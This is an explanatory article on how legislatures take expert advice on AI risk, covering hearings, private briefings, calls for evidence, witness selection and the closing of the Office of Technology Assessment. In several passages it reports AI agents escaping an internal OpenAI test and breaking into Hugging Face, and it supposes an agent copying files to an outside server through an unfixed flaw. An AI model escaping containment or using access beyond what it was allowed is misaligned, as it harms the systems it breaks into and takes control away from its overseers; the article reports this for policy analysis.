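# Expert testimony and expert advice to governments on AI risk

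## Why legislatures ask outside experts about AI

Expert testimony on AI risk is what specialists tell legislatures and governments about the abilities of advanced AI, the harm it could do and the rules that might prevent it. Specialists give this advice both in public sessions and in writing, and a few sit on panels that governments appoint to review the evidence. Legislatures have long taken similar advice on medicines, nuclear power and the climate. Within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the New York City Council and a House of Commons committee each questioned researchers about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

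### Committees, hearings and testimony

A legislature is too large and too busy to study every subject as a body, so it divides its members among committees, each with its own field. Committee members learn that field, monitor government programmes, gather information and recommend action to the full chamber, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*. The UK's select committees are cross-party groups that scrutinise government departments. They run inquiries and publish recommendations, and the government has to reply, as Bennett (2026) explains in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which produced *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), can examine witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and require people to submit documents.

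A hearing is a formal session where a committee takes statements from witnesses and questions them on the record. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the US Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, sorts hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a possible law, oversight hearings review how the government is carrying out existing policy, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. The types overlap, and an investigation often leads to a bill.

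Legislatures usually hold hearings early in the process of making a law. A committee may learn of a problem from an accident or a press report and call witnesses before anyone has drafted a bill. If a bill follows, the committee can hold more hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber for a vote. The committee does not have to take these steps, or to use the testimony if it does. The New York hearing of 5 October 2026 came fairly late in this process, since the council already had ten AI bills before it. An incident prompted the Senate hearing of 30 September.

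Testimony consists of a witness's written statement, opening speech and answers to the committee's questions. These parts differ a good deal in length. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, recounts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that he submitted a full written statement for the Senate hearing and then spoke for five minutes. Senate committees usually post the written statements soon afterwards, but often without the questions and answers, so anyone who wants to know how a witness defended a claim under questioning has to watch the recording.

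### What members know, and what their own staff can add

Few legislators have a technical background. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and five software company executives in a body of 541. By comparison, 47% of senators and 31% of House members have practised law. These counts rely on the occupations that members declare and miss a few people, but a handful more programmers would still leave technical members a small minority. Voters choose members to weigh interests and make decisions, so members have to get technical knowledge from elsewhere.

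In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You studied records of 74,077 congressional hearings and 731,810 witnesses from 1961 to 2018. They measured how much analytical information each witness gave, meaning testimony about causes, consequences and evidence that someone could in principle show to be false. Civil servants and think tank researchers gave the most. Private citizens gave less and spoke more from personal experience. Committees relied more on analytical witnesses when they did not yet have a bill to consider, which is roughly the stage that much of AI policy is still at.

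Ban and colleagues also cite a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that he could tie the proposals in his framework for AI legislation to specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. Lawmakers do sometimes use testimony when they draft laws, and in this case some of it came from the head of a company that the law would regulate.

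Legislatures also employ their own researchers. The largest such office in the United States is the Congressional Research Service (CRS), with a staff of 600 according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*. CRS writes reports, confidential memoranda and briefings for any member or committee that asks. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists CRS publications ranging from a taxonomy of AI terms to legal notes on whether antitrust law lets developers (companies that train advanced AI models) cooperate on safety. Congress can also turn to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose science team gave more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Congress closed a third body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

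The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller. Bennett, who heads it, says it has 13 permanent staff and produces about 30 major briefings a year, each of which takes three to six months. A doctoral student on a 13-week placement typically does much of the research and drafting, reading the literature and interviewing at most 15 people. Reviewers inside and outside Parliament then review the draft. POST does not keep deep technical expertise in-house, and Bennett argues that it does not need to because it draws on academics for each project. Parliament is therefore still consulting outside experts when it uses POST, but through a trained editor.

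These offices are good at explaining a field to newcomers, setting out the law and describing the positions of different groups. Members of rival parties can trust the same document, partly because the offices don't give advice. The Congressional Research Service (2006) said it makes no legislative or policy recommendations, and POST's briefings don't include its own conclusions. Short deadlines also limit what the offices can provide. The director of CRS, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that when there isn't time for a fully referenced memo, her staff ask what the member most urgently needs to know and supply that. And because the offices rely on reading and interviews, they can learn only what someone has published or is willing to say, which leaves out a great deal about AI.

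### Why AI risk is harder than most subjects

**Companies hold much of the evidence.** In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Senate subcommittee took up the case in September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined an invitation to appear. Chris Painter gave the detailed account. He is president of METR, an evaluator (an outside organisation that tests developers' models or investigates incidents). Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. The senators could ask about this incident because they knew of it, but Senator Andy Kim worried about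 incidents that companies may never report.

Governments also have trouble getting information about advanced AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these models but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that this guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents.

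Experts disagree about events that have not happened. At the New York hearing, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the developer Anthropic a month earlier, said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case.

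These answers are hard for a council member to use. No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, as an actuary does with house fires. The two figures may also describe different events, since people could lose control of some AI systems without those systems taking over. Both men had left their companies in protest, Coxon over safety and Turner over a contract with the Pentagon. The gap between their figures is therefore a poor guide to how much the whole field disagrees.

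The facts about AI change faster than parliamentary committees usually work. A POST briefing begun at the end of July, just after the Hugging Face incident, would have appeared between late October and late January. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to work faster. It heard its first witnesses on AI safety on 13 October 2026 and published a report on 18 November, though it could also draw on evidence it had taken in April for another inquiry. It has no plans to close the inquiry, and said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would return to unresolved questions as events required. It also replaced the usual single public call for written evidence with several smaller ones on specific questions. This seems a sensible response, although an inquiry with no end date means more work for witnesses, who may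 have to keep updating their evidence.

### What makes an expert independent

If companies hold the evidence and the experts disagree, a committee needs to know whom each witness represents. An independent expert is someone who is not employed by or under contract to a company whose products are under discussion, and who speaks in a personal capacity rather than delivering an employer's agreed position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists its witnesses in separate groups. Four researchers from outside the big developers, including Kokotajlo, appeared at two o'clock, representatives of four companies at three, and government officials at four.

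The definition is narrow, so many people with strong ties meet it. Someone who left a developer last month meets it, even if they still hold shares from that job, and so does a full-time campaigner. It helps to ask what the expert is independent from. Professor Hanna Brandt, an invented adviser, runs a university laboratory that studies AI safety.

| Independence from | What would weaken it | Brandt's case |
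|---|---|---|
| Developers | A job, a contract or shares | Has it: she has never worked for one and owns no shares |
| Funders | Research money from a body with a stake in the answer | Lacks it: a foundation with a large holding in one developer pays half her laboratory's costs |
| Governments | A public post, or an appointment that ministers can withdraw | Has it: she holds no government role |
| A cause | A position that commits her to promoting one policy | Lacks it: she chairs a campaign for licensing AI developers |

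Brandt can truthfully say that no AI company pays her, but a committee also needs to know about her ties to the foundation and the campaign. How much each tie matters depends on the question. The foundation's shares matter if the committee wants her view of that developer's safety tests, and the campaign matters if the committee is deciding whether to license developers. Neither tie matters much if it wants to know whether a ministry spent its testing budget well.

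Independence from a cause is the easiest of these to misunderstand. Experts lack it if changing their minds would hurt their position or reputation. An expert who has studied the evidence and concluded that licensing is wise can still be independent, and a committee would learn little from experts who had no opinions.

In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the minister for AI how the government had assessed what she called a clear conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. He intended to stay in that post while taking up what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Public bodies often manage such ties through a declaration of interests, a signed list of jobs, funding, shareholdings and other links.

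A government can also commission work without controlling its conclusions. The states that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park mandated the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments chose what the report would study, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

Independent experts can be wrong, and the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that built it. A committee that refused to hear from them would be worse informed.

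### Three questions that advice may answer

Experts may advise a legislature on what is true, how likely something is, or what should be done. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

The Senate hearing had an example of each. Painter's account of the 700 agents was a factual claim that an investigator with OpenAI's logs could check. Kokotajlo's guess of about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 was a claim about likelihood. Logs can't settle it, and even the outcome will be weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound, because a 50% forecast fits either result. A committee would have to look at how Kokotajlo's many other forecasts have turned out. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave advice on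 what should be done. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. That advice depends partly on facts and forecasts and partly on how much risk a society will accept in exchange for faster progress, a question on which a law professor has no more authority than any other citizen.

Some advisers deliberately avoid recommending policy. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated June 2026). The Commons business committee similarly wrote that researchers should inform the choice of which risks to accept, but that a government answerable to Parliament must make it.

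In a live hearing, different kinds of questions get mixed together. Senator Joni Ernst argued against pausing AI development, saying that China would not pause either. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate freely. They were arguing about what the United States should do, but they disagreed about what Beijing would do, and expertise in testing AI models does not qualify anyone to forecast that.

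## Choosing between a hearing, a private briefing, written evidence and a panel

A committee can take advice in public or in private, orally or in writing, and the choice affects what experts will tell it. A company may describe an unrepaired security flaw in a private briefing but not in a public hearing. The table compares five forms of consultation, mostly as they work in the US Congress.

| Form | Who picks the speakers | Public record | Power to compel attendance or truth | Time needed | Good for |
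|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The chair, though the minority party usually picks some | Recording and written statements | Yes: subpoena (a legal order to appear) and oath | Weeks | Testing claims in public |
| Private briefing | Whoever convenes it | Usually none | Rarely | Days to weeks | Confidential facts and basic questions |
| Call for evidence | Nobody: anyone may write in | Committees usually publish submissions | Not through the call itself | Weeks to months | Finding unfamiliar experts, detailed comments on a bill |
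| Panel discussion | The member who organises it | Only if the organiser records it | No | Days to weeks | Drawing attention to a subject |
| Scientific panel | The government or body that appoints it | A published report | Not usually | Months to years | Reviewing a large body of research |

A formal hearing leaves the fullest record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026) lists the date, room and witnesses for a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, and links to each witness's written testimony. Public notice can be short. On 10 April, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) announced a hearing on AI and China for 16 April, though the staff must have started looking for witnesses earlier.

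Most witnesses appear voluntarily. An invitation is not binding, so Sam Altman could decline the one he received in September, whereas a subpoena would have required him to attend. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly lies to a committee's investigation, under oath or not, but an evening discussion organised by one senator is not a committee investigation.

Committees can combine secrecy with these powers by holding a closed hearing. The Senate's intelligence committee scheduled one for 29 April 2026, according to the official Daily Digest as reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026). Closed hearings are routine for intelligence matters, and a committee could also hold one on an AI incident that involves trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw.

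### The AI Insight Forums of 2023

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began holding briefings on AI for all senators. At one on 11 July, defence and intelligence officials gave a classified account of AI and national security, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023). Schumer and three colleagues from both parties then organised nine closed sessions, called AI Insight Forums, which were something between a briefing and a hearing.

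More than 60 senators attended the Senate's first closed-door AI forum on 13 September 2023. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft among the guests. Few hearings could match that attendance, because a hearing mainly draws the members of one committee.

Schumer argued for the forums mainly on the grounds of speed. He wrote to colleagues that they would build on the committees' work by "supercharging the Senate's typical process" so that senators could stay ahead of the technology (quoted in Fortune 2023). He also wanted a basis for legislation that both parties could support. He acknowledged that hearings still mattered (Mintz 2023), and committees held several on AI in the same week.

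The first forum faced a backlash before it met, Fortune reported, over its closed doors and the many chief executives on its guest list. Each problem makes the other worse. When a company head asks for a favourable rule in a public hearing, rivals, reporters and researchers can respond the next day, but in a closed forum only the other guests can.

The guest list for the eighth forum, on risk and doomsday scenarios, was much more varied. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Schumer's office, links to statements from 15 outside participants. Only two, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, worked for leading developers. Four came from universities, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about losing control of AI. Another four came from think tanks and campaigning or research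 groups. The rest were investors or ran other companies, such as the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Two of the investors, Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, have publicly argued that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated.

Publishing the statements answered part of the complaint about secrecy, since anyone can read what each participant wanted the senators to hear. But the discussion stayed private, so outsiders can't find out how Ng replied to Russell, or whether Kaplan conceded anything when a senator pressed him. Because experts disagree so much on this subject, the replies were probably the most useful part.

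After the first forum, Schumer listed several points of agreement, including that government should have a role in regulating AI and should support innovation. The meeting was closed, so the list is the host's own account. In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. They mostly asked the Senate's ordinary committees to consider legislation instead of proposing the text themselves. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law on AI, but dozens of public hearings over the same period hadn't led to one either, so it would be unfair to blame the forum format.

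### Senator Sanders's public panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. It lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch the livestream, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). His guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and, by video from China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Some accounts give the Beijing date, 30 April.

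Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026) wrongly presents the event as a hearing of the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). According to a notice on the page, AI wrote the article, which calls Geoffrey Hinton "Jeffrey" and gives Zeng two wrong names.

Official records contradict the headline. Senate committees must notify the Daily Digest office of the time, place and purpose of their meetings, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Committee Meetings* (2026), and the Digest's schedule for 29 April lists no HELP meeting. The Senate HELP Committee's own calendar lists no AI hearing on that date either. Sanders also could not have called a hearing by himself, because that decision belongs to the chair. The letterhead he used in August lists him as the committee's ranking member, its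 most senior minority member (Sanders, 2026). Xue's institute, I-AIIG, called the event a "public meeting" in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

The mistake matters when someone cites the event, because readers who see that experts told a Senate committee about a danger will assume that members of both parties could question them and that the committee keeps an official record. Here Sanders picked the speakers and asked the questions. All four agreed that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was not exaggerated. They differed on other points, and Zeng told Krueger that he had a more hopeful picture of how a superintelligent AI might treat people. But the panel had no counterpart to Ng and Casado at the eighth forum, a closed event with a wider range of opinion.

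The panel did let Americans hear from people who know Chinese AI policy from the inside. When Senators Ernst and Gallego disagreed in September about how Beijing would treat AI agents, neither had such a person to ask. Xue described China's approach as learning by doing, with general principles first, then basic laws on data and security, and then narrower rules for new products. He rejected the idea that the two countries are in an AI race and proposed that they work together on safety standards. Zeng also asked for scientists to keep "a very independent role", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

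However, both men have ties to their government. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and he said he and Zeng had worked together on the committee that developed its governance principles. They are therefore better sources on what China's rules are than on how well the rules work, although Xue admitted to "weaknesses and problems here and there".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports his reply that if President Trump could meet President Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too. A committee chair who had to keep the support of colleagues from both parties might have avoided that dispute. An advantage of an informal panel is that an individual senator can take the risk.

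### The private briefing planned for September

Sanders chose a private briefing for his next event. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was convening senators on AI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that the briefing would last one hour on 16 September and would be open to senators of both parties but closed to the public. No developer was due to speak. The speakers were to be Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist; Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

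It is clearer that Sanders planned the briefing than that it took place. The accounts from Axios, The Next Web, the news site Common Dreams and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, are all previews. Common Dreams called the event both a "hearing" and a "briefing". The HELP committee's calendar for 16 September lists only a nominations hearing, but a private briefing would not appear there anyway. The briefing is therefore best described as planned, unless a speaker or a senator who attended has confirmed that it took place.

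Meeting in private may well help senators, who can admit that they don't know how an AI agent works or show interest in a policy that their party opposes. It does less for speakers such as Hinton and Tegmark, who already make their case in public. The Next Web argued that a private meeting would also remove some of the pressure to perform for cameras that had shaped the 2023 forums, but those forums were closed too.

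The Next Web also wrote that the three speakers had no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. They had no company to defend, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution about AI. Senators who heard only these three would have good reason to hear from someone who disagreed.

A private briefing is easier to justify when the information is sensitive. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on their latest models and what these could mean for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was withholding one of the models from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. A public hearing on how the model did this might have helped attackers.

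### Calls for evidence

A call for evidence is a committee's public invitation to send in written submissions on stated questions by a deadline. It lets people put themselves forward, whereas the forms so far depend on somebody choosing the speakers. The committee's staff read the submissions, and the members then question some of the people who wrote in, in person and often alongside others who did not. A specialist whom no one in the legislature has heard of can therefore get a point in front of the committee. Writing also suits detail. An engineer can explain over two pages why a definition in a bill would catch the wrong software, which is hard to do in a five-minute speech.

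The House of Commons business committee issued a series of smaller calls for evidence on AI security and heard people in person without waiting for one large round of submissions. Smaller calls let the committee ask about an incident from the previous month. They also favour organisations with staff who watch for new calls. A university researcher with a full teaching load may miss a short deadline, but companies and campaign groups seldom have that problem, so even a large set of submissions is a poor sample of expert opinion.

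Members can also write to a company directly, but they then depend on its goodwill. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI on 31 July for a briefing on the Hugging Face incident. Representative Greg Casar sent the company written questions about its incidents and asked for its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside investigations. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar called the response insufficient because it did not include the logs, though it said the answers revealed significant security errors.

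### Six weeks, a confidential report and a draft bill

Suppose a committee has six weeks before it votes on a bill that would make developers report any "serious incident" to a regulator within 72 hours. The committee also has a confidential report from one developer, whose AI agent copied files to an outside server during a test. The agent used a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Members need to know what happened and whether the bill would have covered it.

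The committee should publish a call for evidence on the first day to give people time to write. The committee could ask only which events a company should have to report, and how soon after an event the company knows enough to make a useful report. Neither question reveals anything about the incident. A deadline at the end of the third week leaves the staff a few days to read the answers.

The private briefing comes in the second week. Members hear first from the developer and then, separately, from an evaluator that has examined the logs, so they can compare the two accounts. Before the developer leaves, it goes through the report with the staff and they agree which facts members may mention in public. Otherwise, members may learn something important that they can't use. The committee also announces its hearing that week and leaves two witness places open for people it finds through the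 call for evidence.

The hearing takes place in the fifth week. The developer repeats the agreed facts under oath, so the public can hold it to an account it first gave in private. The other witnesses then discuss the wording of the bill. One may argue that "serious" would exclude this incident because the copied files did no damage. Another may say that a company rarely understands an incident within 72 hours, and suggest a short early notice followed by a full report. In the last week, the committee amends the text and asks a few of the people who sent written evidence to check the new clauses for technical mistakes.

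This order gives the developer three weeks to polish its answers, because it hears the members' questions in the second week. Holding the hearing first would prevent that, but members would spend much of it asking about things the witness could not discuss in public, and they would not know which refusals were reasonable. Starting with the briefing still seems better, especially since members can check the answers against the evaluator's account.

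A new scientific panel could not finish in six weeks, so the committee should rely on reports that existing panels have already published. The committee also does not need a panel discussion like Sanders's, because it is already paying attention to the bill. If the developer refuses to give a briefing, the committee should hold a closed hearing in the third week instead and, if necessary, issue a subpoena.

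## Choosing the witnesses for a hearing

A U.S. congressional hearing on AI usually has three to five witnesses, so the committee leaves out nearly everyone who knows the subject. The chair has the final say over the list and may already be working on a bill.

### Who decides

Members and their staff first list possible witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) reports that members of the majority party can recommend people, but the chair decides whom to invite. No rule limits the number of witnesses. Some chairs look for a range of views and others want witnesses who will support a particular one, and the rules allow both.

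Since 1970, chamber rules have let minority-party members call their own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In practice, they often settle for getting a witness onto the main panel, where more people will be watching. The committee can subpoena anyone who refuses an invitation, though Ban and colleagues note that people are often eager to testify.

The minority's right is useful only once the chair has scheduled a hearing. In August 2026 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also speak. The decision lay with Johnson and the Republican chairs, and minority members cannot issue subpoenas either (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Minority members sometimes hold a "shadow hearing" instead, which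 resembles a hearing but has none of its legal powers. Democrats on the Select Committee on the CCP announced one for 15 September on human rights in China (*Select Committee and Congressional Executive Commission on China Ranking Members to Hold*, 2026).

In June, the Senate Banking Committee was about to hold a hearing on AI without the people its senior Democrat, Senator Elizabeth Warren, most wanted to question. She wrote to the chair, Tim Scott, to ask for a second hearing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

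A chair can also use a hearing to promote a bill that their own party dislikes. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing of 30 September on rogue AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he used it to promote a coming bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, a position that put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. His panel included a law professor who favoured strict liability. Sam Altman had declined to appear, so the panel had nobody from a developer to argue against the idea.

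Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats will then replace Republicans as the chairs of every committee. Warren and Casar will no longer need a Republican's agreement to get the hearings they asked for, and Hawley will lose his power to schedule hearings.

The UK House of Commons spreads the power to choose witnesses more widely. The whole House elects most select committee chairs by secret ballot, and the parties share out the posts roughly in proportion to their seats, so opposition MPs chair some committees however large the government's majority. Members agree on witnesses together, usually from suggestions by clerks who work for the House rather than a party. No rule reserves a day for the minority's witnesses, so a dissenting MP has less formal protection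 than a member of Congress. But a chair also finds it harder to impose a one-sided list.

### Who has testified since 1960

Ban and colleagues compiled a list of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. (Their book *Hearings on the Hill* uses a slightly smaller set.) They identified affiliations for 732,021 of the witnesses and sorted those witnesses into 18 types. The table lists the eight largest types.

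| Type of witness | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| All other types | 13.9% |

Researchers' share of witnesses has gradually grown, but Congress hears fewer people overall. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in the two-year Congress that began in 1977, and Congress now hears about a fifth as many as it did at the peak.

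Ban and colleagues analysed transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 to find out what kind of information each type of witness provides. They made a list of keywords that suggest analytical information. Some came from the part of a standard dictionary that covers words about thinking, some were words members often use when asking for information, and the rest had similar stems. Each witness's score was the share of their words that were on the list. They then compared the types of witness while allowing for differences between committees, issues and periods.

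Private citizens and religious representatives scored lowest. Private citizens scored 1.7 percentage points below federal officials, which is around 32 fewer keywords in testimony of average length (about 1,923 words).

The scores measure how people talk. A witness who gives a fluent but false explanation of why an AI agent escaped from a test could score as well as one who gives the true explanation, and so could a company lobbyist who mentions only favourable studies. The scores can help a committee that wants more discussion of causes and consequences, but the committee can't use them to judge which witnesses to believe.

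When House committees held hearings without a bill, they gave a larger share of witness places to corporations, officials and researchers. When they had a bill, they invited more witnesses of more types, and gave a larger share of places to unions, trade associations and membership associations. Ban and colleagues think this is because a chair without a bill has no position to defend and is free to learn, while members with a bill want to know who supports it and how it might affect the next election. A simpler reason may also be that a draft bill gives the groups it would affect something specific to object to.

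The paper measures variety by squaring each type's share of the witnesses, adding the squares and subtracting the total from one. Four witnesses of four different types score 0.75, and four of the same type score zero. The formula does not include the witnesses' opinions, so a company, a union, a think tank and a university would score 0.75 even if they all supported the bill.

Ban and colleagues also compared hearings on legislation held when the president's party controlled the House with those held when it did not. Under divided government, the share of witnesses who were federal officials was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities was two points higher. The drop in officials was concentrated on issues that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. A House majority may not want to give the other party's administration a platform on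 the president's priorities.

The United States will have divided government again from January 2027, so the pattern could apply to AI. But the effect is small. If every hearing had four witnesses, there would be about one fewer official in every ten hearings and one more researcher in every twelve. The estimate also leaves out oversight hearings, where committees question officials about their work. Democrats may well call more officials to those, starting with the two that Warren asked for.

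### What closing the Office of Technology Assessment did

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies and advise on them. Committees could request a study, but individual members could not. Committees valued the office's staff, who knew the research community and could help them sort through competing expert opinions. A committee choosing between two AI researchers who contradict each other would want similar help.

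Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time since 1952. Speaker Newt Gingrich had promised to shrink the government, and the new majority applied this to Congress too. It ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, cut the other support agencies and reduced committee staff.

Ban and colleagues wanted to know whether committees then invited more outside researchers to replace the advice they had lost. A lot else changed in Congress in 1995, so comparing a committee's witnesses before and after that year isn't enough. They therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a group that it mostly did not affect.

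Two House committees had relied heavily on OTA: the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. They requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers fell from 10% to 6% of witnesses at the heavy users and from 8% to 7% at the other committees. The share at the heavy users fell by four percentage points, but it would probably have fallen by one anyway, as it did at the others. The estimated effect of the closure is therefore a drop of three points.

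Before the reform, researchers made up an average of 7.3% of witnesses. After it, their share at the two committees that were heavy users fell by at least 24% of that average, or roughly 1.8 percentage points, relative to the other committees. The drop continued in the following Congresses. The two committees also heard fewer witnesses overall at first, but that difference soon disappeared.

Committees that lost their in-house experts also called fewer outside experts, probably because finding a good technical witness takes work and staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had helped with it. Committee staff could not easily take over this work while their own numbers were falling. The chair of the House science committee still wrote in 2019 that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA".

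The method works only if both groups of committees would have changed in the same way had OTA survived. Ban and colleagues found no sign that the groups were already diverging before 1995, which supports that assumption. But only two committees were heavy users, and both dealt with science and industry. If their new Republican chairs wanted fewer academics for some other reason, such as disagreements over environmental rules, the method would wrongly attribute that drop to the closure. The study also counts witnesses by employer, so an engineer from a chip company counts as a corporate witness however technical the testimony. I think the result is good evidence that in-house expertise helps committees find researchers, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

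### The "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held the best-known early hearings on AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings in the subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" series, about 15 hours in total. Leach first listed the witnesses and their affiliations, then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them by theme to find the beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

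Leach concludes that the technology industry promoted three beliefs and that senators adopted them:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, for example in medicine and on climate change.
- Nobody can stop its development. Blumenthal said of a pause that "I don't think it's going to happen".
- American companies are building AI that carries American values, and heavy regulation would help China or imitate it.

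The argument depends partly on how many witnesses came from industry, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Leach's text says that 21 people testified, but also that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix names 21. The hearings had three or four witnesses each, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen. A recount from the appendix gives these totals:

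| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no technology industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Industry's share is therefore 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on whether the count includes people with a second affiliation and people who had left. The lowest figure seems the fairest. The three people with a second affiliation include Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the large AI companies. One of the two who had left, William Saunders, had worked at OpenAI and appeared at a hearing for insiders' perspectives. Even among the eight people in the lowest count, three ran small companies and appeared at the hearing on election deepfakes, where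 their interests were quite different from OpenAI's.

Still, eight of 21 (38%) is a lot compared with the 8.9% of witnesses who came from corporations in Ban and colleagues' data. Those data cover every subject Congress deals with, so they are only a rough benchmark.

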